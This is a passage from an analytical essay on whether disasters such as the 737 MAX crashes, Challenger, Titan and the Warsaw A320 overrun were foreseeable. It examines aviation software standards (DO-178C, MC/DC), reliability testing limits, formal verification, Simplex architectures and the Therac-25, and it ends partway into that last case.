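The case for grounding the 737 Max therefore depended almost entirely on a number that nobody had measured properly. The inspector general found that the FAA had followed its usual process for assessing risk after an accident, according to HSToday. But AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* noted that the agency lacked quantifiable data on how people respond to faults and that its guidance was a decade old.

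On March 10, 2019, a false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after takeoff and killed all 157 people aboard. Ethiopian investigators reported that the crew had cut the power to the tail's motor, as the directive advised, but couldn't move the tail by hand. The airplane was flying very fast with its engines still at takeoff thrust, which made the tail harder to move. When power returned to the motor, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The FAA grounded the fleet on March 13, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted. It lifted the order in November 2020, after a 20-month review of MCAS. The revised software compares both sensors and activates only once per event, and pilots now have to train for it in a simulator.

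People still disagree about what kind of failure this was. According to AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*, two senior Republicans on the House committee stressed that the FAA had followed its certification process and relied on assumptions that now needed re-evaluation. The Democratic staff agreed that the airplane had complied with the rules, and took this as proof that the rules were defective. Both readings are compatible with premise 2. A Boeing employee had asked about the single sensor roughly 17 months before the airplane carried passengers, so this kind of disaster was foreseeable even if the FAA followed every procedure.

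Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, which strengthened the FAA's direct oversight of certification, limited what it can delegate to manufacturers and required new safety reporting. The act also ordered a study of the FAA's risk method by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The panel made 13 recommendations, although the FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 analysis with it, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The act gave the FAA 60 days to issue a policy on appeals against certification decisions, but the Senate Commerce Committee complained that the final version took effect only in January 2023. The committee had already found that, during the MAX's recertification, Boeing improperly influenced FAA simulator tests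 of pilots' reaction times, which were supposed to check the assumption that had failed.

### Challenger and Titan

Before the Challenger accident, NASA's engineers and managers already disagreed about the probability of losing a shuttle. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, reports estimates from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. Feynman, who sat on the commission, observed that at 1 in 100,000 NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

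The Hand formula is nearly useless when estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a thousand. If losing a shuttle and its crew costs $3 billion, a precaution that halves the risk is worth $15 million per flight using the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, but $15,000 using the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000.

The record of 24 flights without a loss was only weak evidence for the managers' figure, because even if the true risk was 1 in 100, there was a 79% chance of 24 safe flights. Other evidence supported the engineers' estimate. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable.

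On earlier flights, hot gas had also leaked past some of the seals and eroded others. In one case the erosion went a third of the way to the depth at which a seal had failed in an experiment, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had not expected any erosion. If a crack runs a third of the way through a new bridge's beam under its normal load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. Nobody understood why the erosion varied from flight to flight, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next one.

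Warning signs also preceded the loss of the submersible Titan, but no one had estimated its probability of failure. It imploded on June 18, 2023, on its way to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people aboard. Its hull was mostly carbon fiber, a material with little history in crewed deep-diving vessels. In 2018 David Lochridge, director of marine operations at the Titan's operator, OceanGate, raised safety concerns in writing, and the company fired him. The first hull cracked in 2019, and OceanGate replaced it. In July 2022 people aboard heard a loud bang as the Titan surfaced from its 80th dive, and the hull's strain gauges gave different readings from then on.

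OceanGate kept diving after the bang. The NTSB concluded in its 2025 report that layers of the hull had separated, and that OceanGate had misread its own monitoring data and didn't know the vessel should come out of service. The company also didn't know how strong the hull was, because it hadn't tested it adequately. In an August 2025 report, Coast Guard investigators called the deaths preventable. Even without a precise probability of failure, a thorough inspection was clearly worth its cost, because the alternative was to send people back down in a hull of unknown strength.

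### How disasters look afterwards

All of these accounts come from people who knew the outcome, which is a serious problem for premise 2. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of knowing the outcome in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave students a description of a little-known war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked them to assign probabilities to four possible outcomes. Some students received only the description. Others were also told that a particular outcome had occurred, and Fischhoff varied which one.

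Students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those who believed it had happened gave it 57%. For a stalemate that ended in a peace settlement, the average rose from 12% to 27%. Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, or as students who didn't know it would. They still gave the reported outcome too high a probability, so they were largely unaware of how much knowing the outcome had influenced them.

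Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested the same effect on a legal judgment in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). One group read evidence from a hearing, held before any flood, on whether a city should pay for a precaution against a river flood, and 24% thought the precaution was worth taking. Another group read parallel evidence from a trial held after a flood, and 57% found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. A third group was warned about hindsight but did no better. The precaution cost the same in every version, but the flood had raised people's estimate of its probability, which is P in the Hand formula.

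A second bias arises because investigators search the files for warnings after a disaster, while almost nobody searches the files of products that worked. The House committee received an estimated 600,000 pages of records, and that many pages from any large engineering project would contain some alarming messages. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the signs of trouble with the seals looked mixed, weak or routine to the people who received them.

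Suppose there are 10,000 chemical plants, and at 1,000 of them an engineer has written a warning. In a given year, three of those 1,000 plants have a disaster, as do nine of the other 9,000. Investigators will find a warning on file in three of the 12 disasters and ask why nobody acted on it. But 997 of the 1,000 plants with warnings had no disaster that year. The warnings were still informative, since a plant with one was three times as likely to have a disaster. Whether the owners should have acted depends on whether 3 in 1,000 is above B/L, not on whether their plant later had a disaster.

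### Judging by what was known at the time

A fairer test of foreseeability relies on documents written before the disaster, because hindsight can't change their contents, although it can affect which documents people choose and how they read them. The test requires dated evidence that someone had identified the mechanism by which the product could fail, that precursor events had occurred in which this mechanism caused no disaster or a smaller one, and that someone had recorded an estimate of the probability.

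| Case | Named mechanism | Precursor events | Estimate on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX, before the first crash | One false sensor reading sets off MCAS | A slow response in a simulator; a test flight in which MCAS fought the pilot | None for the redesigned system |
| 737 MAX, before the second crash | The same | A crash and a near-crash | More than 15 crashes without a fix |
| Challenger | Hot gas gets past a seal | Leaks and erosion on earlier flights | 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 |
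| Titan | The carbon-fiber hull breaks down | A crack in the first hull; a bang and altered strain readings in the second | None |
| Chlorofluorocarbons in 1930 | None | None | None |

Knowing the failure mechanism matters most, because otherwise nobody knows what to guard against. Precursors show that the mechanism occurs in practice, and they make a warning harder to dismiss as one of the many that come to nothing. The second MAX crash meets the test most clearly. The kind of failure behind the first crash was also foreseeable, but the precursors were weaker, and a reasonable person could have thought the danger small.

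A regulator shouldn't excuse a company for lacking a risk estimate. OceanGate had none because it hadn't done the tests that would have produced one, and punishing companies only for ignoring estimates would encourage them not to make any. When there is a known failure mechanism and a precursor, the lack of an estimate is a reason to require one before allowing the product to stay in use. A regulator could find out how often this rule would raise false alarms only by applying it to products that never failed.

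## What exhaustive correctness demands and what it proves

Premise 3 is that stricter engineering would prevent disasters that foresight alone doesn't. Airliner software is a good test of this because regulators have asked its makers for something close to exhaustive correctness since the 1980s. Most makers follow DO-178C, a guideline that the standards bodies RTCA (United States) and EUROCAE (Europe) published in December 2011. It updates DO-178B, which dates from 1992 and has a much longer record in service.

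### From a danger to a list of checks

Engineers first study how each system on the airplane could go wrong. They rate the worst effect of a software failure on aviation's severity scale, from minor to catastrophic, and the rating determines the software's level. At higher levels, the developer must meet more objectives, such as showing that every requirement has a test. Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) counts the objectives in DO-178B, and DO-178C changed the totals only slightly. Holloway's *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* sets out how much of the code the tests must exercise at each level.

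| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178B | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 66 | Every condition, shown to change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 65 | Every decision, with each possible outcome |
| C | Major | 57 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 28 | No set share of the code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

Suppose a cargo door may unlock only if the airplane is parked and either the loader or the pilot has pressed an unlock switch. The developers turn this requirement into more detailed ones, then into code and tests, and they record every link. An inspector can then trace the requirement to its code and tests, or trace any line of code back to the requirement behind it. A line with no requirement behind it might be a leftover maintenance command that opens the door, which no tester would try because no requirement mentions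 it.

People outside the development team must do some of the checks, and the number of such checks grows with the level. A programmer who has misread a requirement is likely to misread it again when she writes the test.

### Four tests out of eight

The strictest coverage rule, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), applies only to Level A. The door has three conditions: A (the airplane is parked), B (the loader has pressed the switch) and C (the pilot has pressed the switch). It should unlock if "A and (B or C)" is true. The three conditions have eight combinations, but MC/DC requires testing only four.

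| Test | A: parked | B: loader's switch | C: pilot's switch | The door should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Unlock |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Stay locked |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Stay locked |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Unlock |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the result changes, so A has an effect of its own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. Tests 1 and 2 alone would satisfy Level B's weaker rule, even though a program that ignored the pilot's switch would pass both.

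Testing every combination of n conditions takes 2ⁿ tests, while MC/DC usually takes n + 1, so the saving grows quickly with n. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) reported on the Level A software of five airborne systems, which contained about 20,000 logical expressions. Four-fifths had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. At 100 tests a second, testing all the combinations of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years, whereas 37 tests take less than half a second. According to *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test cases* (2025), 99.7% of the decisions in large avionics systems have a simple form for which n + 1 tests are always enough.

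Those four tests can still miss a dangerous mistake. Suppose the programmer forgets the parentheses and writes "A and B or C". In most programming languages this means "(A and B) or C", so the pilot's switch would unlock the door in flight. The faulty program gives the right answer in all four tests, and the tests satisfy MC/DC for the faulty code too. If the tester had replaced test 2 with one in which the airplane is flying and only the pilot presses the switch, she would still have satisfied the rule and would have caught the error. Holloway notes that the committee behind DO-178B wanted developers to explore all the logic in Level A software, but settled for MC/DC because it considered that impractical.

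MC/DC helps check the requirements as well as the code, because developers have to derive the tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercise. If part of the code never runs, either the requirements lack detail or the code does something nobody asked for. Rushby points out that a company could replace MC/DC with an equally thorough method of testing and lose this way of finding both problems.

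### Why regulators don't ask for a measured failure rate

All these objectives concern correctness, but the limit for a catastrophic failure is a rate of one per billion flight hours. It would seem simpler to measure that rate by running the software for long enough and counting the failures.

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to see one failure in a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails, so a tester with one copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait is still 114 years. A single failure would also be far too little evidence to establish the failure rate.

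A long run of trials without a failure is also evidence about how likely failure is. If the probability of failure in each trial is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

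Even a perfect record proves little at these rates. The fleet of 1,000 airplanes in the earlier example flies 90 million hours in its working life. If its software never fails, the rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 30 million per hour, and that bound is more than 30 times the limit. A regulator who wanted evidence before the first flight that the rate was below one in a billion per hour would need 3 billion hours of testing without a failure.

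The rule also depends on two conditions that are hard to meet. The trials have to resemble real use, and nobody may change the program during them, since a repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, report that the British nuclear industry treats any changed program as a new one, whose reliability has to be demonstrated from the beginning.

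Finding and fixing faults doesn't get around the problem. Butler and Finelli looked at an earlier experiment in which testers removed the faults from a program one at a time. After the first repair, the program failed on 98% of inputs. After the sixth, it failed on 0.08%. Assuming that the improvement would continue at the same pace, Butler and Finelli calculated that the program would reach the required rate after 23 repairs, but that finding the 23rd fault alone would take 340,000 years. Each fault takes longer to find than the last because those that remain rarely cause failures.

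Measurement works when the target is lower or the program is small. Some reactor protection systems, which act only in an emergency, are allowed to fail once in 10,000 emergencies. By Littlewood and Strigini's figures, 46,000 realistic emergencies without a failure would demonstrate this with 99% confidence, and a simulator can produce that many. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) described an ordinary 32-core computer that could, within a day, test every possible input to a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three switches. He argued that developers who only follow a standard may miss such chances to measure.

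### Programs that fail together

Redundancy seems to offer a way around the testing problem. An airplane can carry three computers and follow the majority, so that one broken computer does no harm. Identical programs would all contain the same mistakes, so three teams could each write a program from the same specification. If each program fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail on the same input about three times in a trillion. At one input per second, the system would then fail about once in 93 million hours. To support that claim, testers would only need to show that each program fails on no more than one input in a million.

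John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They obtained 27 versions of one program and ran them all on the same million inputs. According to Butler and Finelli, the versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, and several failed on the same input much more often than they would if failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with 99% confidence, and others got the same result in later experiments. Programmers who work separately can still make mistakes on the same difficult part of a problem.

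This is a correlated failure, and it can invalidate the calculation. If the three programs on the airplane always failed on the same inputs, the system would fail about once in 280 hours. The figure for a real system lies somewhere between 280 hours and 93 million hours, and testing can't determine it precisely enough. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably never detect it. These experiments used programs that failed often enough to study, so they don't show how strongly failures are correlated in very good programs. They do show that a company can't assume the failures are independent. Separate versions may well make a system safer, but nobody can reliably measure by how much.

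### How checks on correctness bear on a failure rate

Level A has 66 objectives, one more than Level B, and requires more independent checking, yet its permitted failure rate is a hundredth of Level B's. It isn't obvious why slightly more evidence of correctness should make failures a hundred times rarer.

Rushby's answer, which builds on earlier work by Littlewood, Strigini and others, is that the checks make it more likely that the program has no dangerous fault at all. Such a program never causes a safety failure, however long it runs. He writes the bound as

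P(failure) ≤ P(the program is imperfect) × P(failure if it is imperfect)

Nuclear regulators treat the program as certainly imperfect and use testing to reduce the probability that an imperfect program will fail. Aviation regulators in effect set that probability to 1. Meeting the limit would then require believing that the program is perfect, with only a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong.

Rushby doubts that the checks justify anything like this. From incidents in service, he guesses that recent aircraft software fails about once in 10 million hours, or more often. If the heavy testing of whole airplanes already ensures that an imperfect program fails less than once in 1,000 hours, the checks may provide only about 99.99% confidence that a Level A program has no dangerous fault. He makes clear that these are rough guesses, but they suggest that nobody has shown that aircraft software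 meets the one-in-a-billion target.

### Proving a program correct

A mathematical proof can cover every input without running any of them. In formal verification, engineers write in a formal language what a program must do, then prove that the code can't do anything else. A proof-checking program verifies each step. This method would be trivial to apply to the cargo door, where the missing parentheses would make the proof impossible.

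The best-known large example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls other programs' access to the computer's memory and processor. Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed the proof in 2009. They wrote a specification of what the kernel should do, then a more detailed version, and proved that the C code behaves only in ways the specification allows. The kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C took about two person-years to design and write, while the proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took some 20 person-years, including work on reusable tools.

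Even this proof depends on assumptions. The original version assumed that the compiler translates the C code correctly, that the hardware works as described, and that about 600 lines of assembly code and the startup code contain no errors. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors, which removed the need to trust the compiler on those processors. The proof still assumes that the hardware works as described, and it doesn't show that the specification describes what users need.

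Formal proof could become much cheaper if AI models do most of the writing. By 2025 language models were already producing machine-checked proofs of theorems and of small programs. Proofs suit them unusually well because the checker rejects a bad proof whoever wrote it, so a model's mistakes waste computing time but don't let a fault through. But part of the expense of verifying seL4 came from finding the many facts that hold at every step of a large program's execution, and success on small programs is weak evidence that models can find them. Cheaper proofs also wouldn't improve a poor specification. If an engineer forgets to require that the door stay locked in flight, a model can prove that the code meets its specification even if the code lets the door unlock.

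A supplement to DO-178C lets developers use formal analysis in place of some tests. The analysis may raise false alarms but must never miss an error of the kind it is meant to detect.

### How strict rules change what engineers build

Programs that need this much checking are expensive per line, so engineers have reason to keep them small. One way is to write a large program to ordinary standards and add a small, simple monitor. If the large program breaks a safety rule, the monitor raises an alarm and the other systems ignore the large program's output. Rushby favors this design because engineers can realistically hope to make a small monitor perfect. The design replaces a wrong action with no action, which is an improvement when the airplane can do without the function for a while.

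Aircraft software has grown overall despite the pressure to keep it small. Rushby cites a historical trend of flight software doubling in size every two years. If the number of faults per line stays the same, the total number of faults grows just as fast.

Strict rules also discourage changes. Suppose that checking a program again costs $2 million, however small the repair. If each repair is worth $300,000 to the company, it will wait until it has seven before it issues a new version, and crews will fly with known faults in the meantime. Littlewood and Strigini say that makers of safety-critical software have much higher costs, later releases and slower innovation than the rest of the industry. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, describes a survey in which many aviation developers called MC/DC difficult and exorbitantly expensive, though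 they bear that cost and so aren't neutral judges of it.

Because a change can cost so much, manufacturers have a reason to do what Boeing did with the 737 MAX and modify an approved design instead of starting again. Keeping an old design can be safe, since its faults have had decades to appear. Rushby thinks the slow pace even helps the rules work. Airliners resemble one another and new generations arrive 10 or 20 years apart, so one standard fits them all and a slow committee can keep up. Reusing a design becomes dangerous when engineers add something new and the old evidence no longer applies.

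### The overrun at Warsaw

On September 14, 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw during a thunderstorm, with a strong tailwind and a wet runway. The right wheels touched down 770 meters from the start of the runway, and the left wheels followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 meters, according to the accident report that the University of Bielefeld reproduces. Until then, the airplane's automatic systems had locked out the spoilers, which press an airplane onto its wheels, and the thrust reversers, which turn engine thrust forward to slow it. The pilot had tried the wheel brakes after the first touch, but they didn't become effective until 13 seconds after touchdown, according to the synopsis *warsaw a320*. The airplane ran off the end of the runway and over an earth bank. Two of the 70 people aboard died, as Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-211 D-AIPN, Tuesday 14 September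 1993* records.

The software blocked reverse thrust until the shock absorbers showed that the airplane was on the ground, and the left one hadn't compressed. The precaution was reasonable because reverse thrust in the air can destroy an airplane. In 1991 a thrust reverser deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 as it climbed over Thailand, and all 223 people aboard died. The designers at Airbus had guarded against that kind of accident, but they hadn't allowed for a landing in which the shock absorber on one side stays uncompressed for nine seconds.

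None of the checks described so far would have caught this. In simplified form, the rule was "left side down and right side down". A tester could have tried all four combinations, found that the reversers stayed locked when only one side was down, and recorded a pass. A formal proof would also have succeeded. A monitor might not have helped either, because monitors usually work by disabling a function, and the danger at Warsaw came from a function that wasn't available.

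In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, Daniels (2014) cites the Warsaw accident as typical of computer-related incidents on commercial flights. In most of the incidents in one compendium, the software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe in a situation nobody had foreseen. Rushby goes further and attributes essentially all flight software failures to bad requirements and none to programming errors. The later 737 MAX crashes fit the same pattern, because the MCAS software worked as its designers had intended.

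DO-178C isn't presented as a way to catch such errors. Holloway explains that it assumes other engineers have already supplied every requirement needed for safety. Correct software is safe if that assumption holds, but if a requirement is missing, software can meet all the written ones and still be unsafe. Premise 3 therefore depends on premise 2, because strict checking prevents a disaster only if somebody foresaw the situation well enough to write a requirement for it.

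### Whether the standards reduce accidents

The safety record looks excellent. When Daniels wrote in 2014, more than 22,000 certified jet airplanes were in service, and nobody had blamed the loss of an airliner in passenger service on software that failed to meet its requirements. Software has also prevented many accidents. Half of all aviation deaths used to occur when crews flew working airplanes into the ground, and Rushby credits a software-based warning system with largely ending these crashes.

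It is much harder to say how much credit the standard deserves for the record. Every large airliner has to meet it or an equivalent, so there are no similar airplanes without it to compare. Companies don't publish their defect data. Twenty-two years after DO-178B was published, Daniels found no public experimental evidence of whether it works, and no public evidence that its higher levels produce fewer faults than its lower ones. One analyst, Andy German, had compared faults found by automatic code analysis and reported no significant difference between Levels A and B. His result weakens the claim that the extra work at Level A makes software a hundred times safer, but it doesn't prove that the work is useless, because faults found this way may be harmless in flight.

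Other explanations for the record are plausible. Aircraft makers had long experience and a strong safety culture before they used much software. Pilots also rescue some flights when the software malfunctions. In 2005 a faulty sensor unit disrupted the flight of a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, and the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. Daniels worries that airlines have relied on such rescues more than they realize, and that crews are losing the skill to perform them.

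He proposed an experiment in which one team would check an existing open-source program to Level D, and another would check the same program to Level C, then add the work for Levels B and A. The researchers would record the defects found and the effort required at each step. This would show which objectives find defects, but not how many of those defects would have brought down an airplane. *Explicate ’78*, a research project that the FAA co-sponsored, wrote out DO-178C's unstated argument for how its objectives serve its purpose. Writing out the argument makes weak steps easier to find, but it can't show how often the method works.

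The best evidence for the standard is that investigators almost never trace aviation incidents to programming errors, which are common in ordinary software. This is consistent with the standard being good at removing such errors, although nobody can say which of its 66 objectives contribute most. Premise 3 therefore has reasonable support for faults in implementing a requirement, but very little for faults in the requirement itself.

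### Systems that learn from data

The method fails when engineers can't write requirements detailed enough to check code against. Suppose a neural network, a program that learns from examples, has to find the runway in camera images. Engineers use a learned system for this because nobody can list the patterns of light and dark that make up a runway in every kind of weather. They can require that the network find the runway, but they can't break that requirement down into the detailed ones that DO-178C calls for.

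Coverage rules become almost meaningless for neural networks. A network's code is mostly a short routine that multiplies and adds numbers, and it is much the same whether the network recognizes runways or cats. Processing a single picture may exercise every statement. The network's behavior depends on millions of learned numbers, and an inspector can't trace any one of them to a requirement.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing an alternative called learning assurance. Under its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, developers define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their training and test data represent those conditions, and measure how well the trained system performs on data it hasn't seen. In November 2025 the agency proposed more detailed specifications. EUROCAE and SAE International, an American engineering standards body,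 have been drafting a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983.

Much of this evidence is statistical, so the 3/n rule applies again. If the runway finder makes no mistakes on 3 million representative pictures, its developers can say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than one picture in a million. At ten pictures a second, that still allows a mistake about every 28 hours, although many of those would last a tenth of a second and do no harm. The pictures also have to be representative, and a collection of ordinary landings would lack unusual situations like the landing at Warsaw.

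EASA's 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more independent automation for later. A pilot using one of the covered systems can notice a mistake and take over, but only if she still has the skill to land without it.

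## The case for simple designs that fail rarely but badly

Most software gets far less checking than aviation demands, and most of it works well enough. Its makers leave rare situations unhandled because they expect the failures to cost less than preventing them. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, credits light regulation with America's success in computers, software and the internet. But he thinks AI needs somewhat more regulation. Strict engineering therefore competes with a practice that has decades of results behind it.

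### Worse is better

Richard Gabriel gave the best-known explanation of those results in *The Rise of Worse is Better* (1989). He worked on Lisp, an elegant programming language that was losing ground to a cruder one called C. Programmers at Bell Labs in New Jersey had designed C for writing the Unix operating system. Gabriel compared their priorities with those of designers at MIT and Stanford, who tried to build what he called "the right thing".

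| Quality | The right thing (MIT) | Worse is better (New Jersey) |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Matters more for the people using the design than for its inner workings | Comes before everything else, and matters most in the inner workings |
| Correctness | No visible errors are acceptable | Slightly less important than simplicity |
| Consistency | As important as correctness | Can give way to simplicity, though dropping rare cases is better |
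| Completeness | Must cover every case that people can reasonably expect | Must give way whenever it would complicate the inner workings |

Gabriel illustrated the difference with a conversation between an MIT programmer and one who worked on Unix. The MIT programmer asked what Unix did when it was interrupted during a long job for another program, such as reading a file. MIT's system restarted the job after the interruption, which was invisible to the other program. Unix sometimes abandoned the job and reported that it hadn't finished, so the other program had to request it again.

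The MIT behavior is harder to program because the operating system has to undo the half-finished job and return the other program to its state just before it made the request. The Unix behavior kept the operating system simple but left Unix programmers to handle the rare case. If 1,000 programmers need to write the extra check and one in 20 forgets, 50 programs will fail when an interruption comes at the wrong moment.

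Gabriel nevertheless argued that the New Jersey approach was better for software. By his estimate, Unix and C provided 50% to 80% of what people wanted. They spread like a virus because they ran on small, slow computers and were easy to adapt to new ones. Their many users then had a reason to improve them, perhaps to 90%. Meanwhile, designers of the right thing were still working on the last 20% of the features, which takes 80% of the effort. Gabriel wrote that in 1987 the programs that translate Lisp for the computer were about as good as those for C, but that far more experts wanted to improve the C ones. His prediction that Unix would win has held up well, since its descendants and imitations now run nearly all smartphones and most web servers.

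His condition was that the first version has to be "basically good". He warned against concluding that C was the right tool for AI software, because he thought that half-solution wasn't basically right. He gave no test for whether a first version is good enough, but a sensible one is to ask what happens in the cases the design leaves out. Later versions of an operating system can add missing features, but they can't undo deaths that the first version caused.

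Operating systems also leave out most protection against deadlock, in which programs wait for each other forever. One program might hold the printer and wait for the scanner, while another holds the scanner and waits for the printer. The operating system could prevent this by checking every request in advance, but the checks would slow everything down. Unix and Windows mostly ignore the problem and leave the user to restart. Andrew Tanenbaum's textbook *Modern Operating Systems* calls this the ostrich algorithm.

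For an office computer, ignoring deadlocks is the right decision. If a deadlock freezes a worker's computer once every five years and she loses ten minutes each time, she loses an average of two minutes a year. If she spends 200 hours a year waiting for the computer, and preventing deadlocks would slow it by 1%, she would lose two hours a year to prevention, or 60 times as much. This calculation assumes that a restart does little harm, which isn't true for a computer that controls a hospital ventilator.

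### Fewer cases or fewer parts

People call a design simple either because it handles fewer cases or because it has fewer parts. A thermostat that does something unpredictable when its sensor comes loose is simple because its designer ignored that case. An electrical fuse is simple because it is little more than a piece of wire, but it cuts off an excessive current whatever the cause. Strict rules can conflict with the first kind of simplicity, but the second kind can make a system safer.

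In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow gave a reason to want fewer parts. He described systems that are both complex, meaning that their parts can affect each other in unplanned ways, and tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads quickly to the next with little time to step in. In such systems, he argued, small failures will eventually combine into an accident that the designers did not anticipate. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. Going from 10 parts to 100 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 4,950.

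The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania was one of Perrow's main examples. A pump failure raised the pressure in the reactor, and a relief valve opened and then failed to close. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it had closed. They misread the water level and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the reactor's core melted, though none of these faults would have been a disaster alone.

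Perrow's theory doesn't predict how often such accidents will happen, so an accident that is inevitable in his sense can still be rare enough to accept. He classed airliners as complex and tightly coupled, yet fatal accidents per flight have fallen greatly since he wrote.

*The Limits of Safety* (1993), political scientist Scott Sagan's study of American nuclear weapons, applies Perrow's reasoning to safeguards. The US Air Force kept a nuclear-armed bomber flying near its radar station at Thule, Greenland, so that if the station went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked it or a communication line had broken. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the station. Its bombs didn't produce a nuclear explosion, but one could have destroyed the station and been mistaken for a Soviet attack, the kind of error the flights were meant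 to prevent.

A safeguard helps only if it prevents more failures than it causes. Suppose a plant's cooling pump fails once in 100 years, and a backup would work 99 times out of 100. With the backup, the plant should lose cooling only once in 10,000 years. If the backup also starts a serious fire once in 1,000 years, the plant has a disaster about once in 900 years, which is still much better than once in 100. If the backup started a fire once in 50 years, the plant would be safer without it. MCAS, the software that crashed two 737 MAX airplanes, was also added to improve how the airplane handled.

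Perrow and Sagan thus give opponents of strict rules a better argument than the cost of compliance. A rule that requires engineers to handle every rare case, or add a safeguard for each one, makes the system larger and gives its parts new ways to interact. The objection is strongest when each safeguard is complicated and connected to the rest of the system.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

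Engineers can sometimes avoid choosing between a capable system and one simple enough to check. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes a method called Simplex, in which a small verified program can take over from a complex one.

He explains the idea with two programs that sort a list. One is fast but too complicated to prove correct, and the other is slow but proven correct. The system runs the fast program with a time limit and checks that its output is sorted. If the output is late or out of order, the slow program sorts the list instead. A separate safeguard stops the fast program from adding or deleting items, because an empty list would pass the check.

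For a million items, a good fast program needs about 20 million comparisons, the check needs one million, and a slow program might need 500 billion. At 100 million comparisons a second, the fast program and the check together take about a fifth of a second, while the slow program takes well over an hour. A fault in the fast program can therefore delay the answer but can't make it wrong.

A program that flies an airplane is harder to check, because nobody may be able to tell at once whether a command is right. Simplex checks only whether the simple controller could still recover the airplane after the complex controller's command, and rejects the command if it couldn't. Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal controller is new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses methods that Boeing developed for the 747 and had relied on for more than 25 years. The normal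 controller should keep the airplane within the limits that the secondary one can handle.

Simplex replaces the complex controller with a simpler one that still does the essential job, unlike a monitor that only switches a function off. It is also a better use of effort than hoping that several complicated programs will fail independently. Sha's article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* concludes that a simple, reliable core matters more than the degree of diversity, according to Foo's slides of the same name.

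The method requires engineers to know which conditions are recoverable and to have a simple controller that is good enough. They have both for flying an airplane level, but nobody has defined the safe conditions or built a small, verified substitute for a program that answers medical questions.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a government-owned company. Clinics in the United States and Canada installed 11. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) uses lawsuits and regulators' files to reconstruct how the machine overdosed patients.

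The machine could treat a patient with electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment used an electron beam about 100 times as strong as the one for electron treatment. The beam hit a target to produce X-rays, which a filter then spread and weakened. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received a massive overdose.

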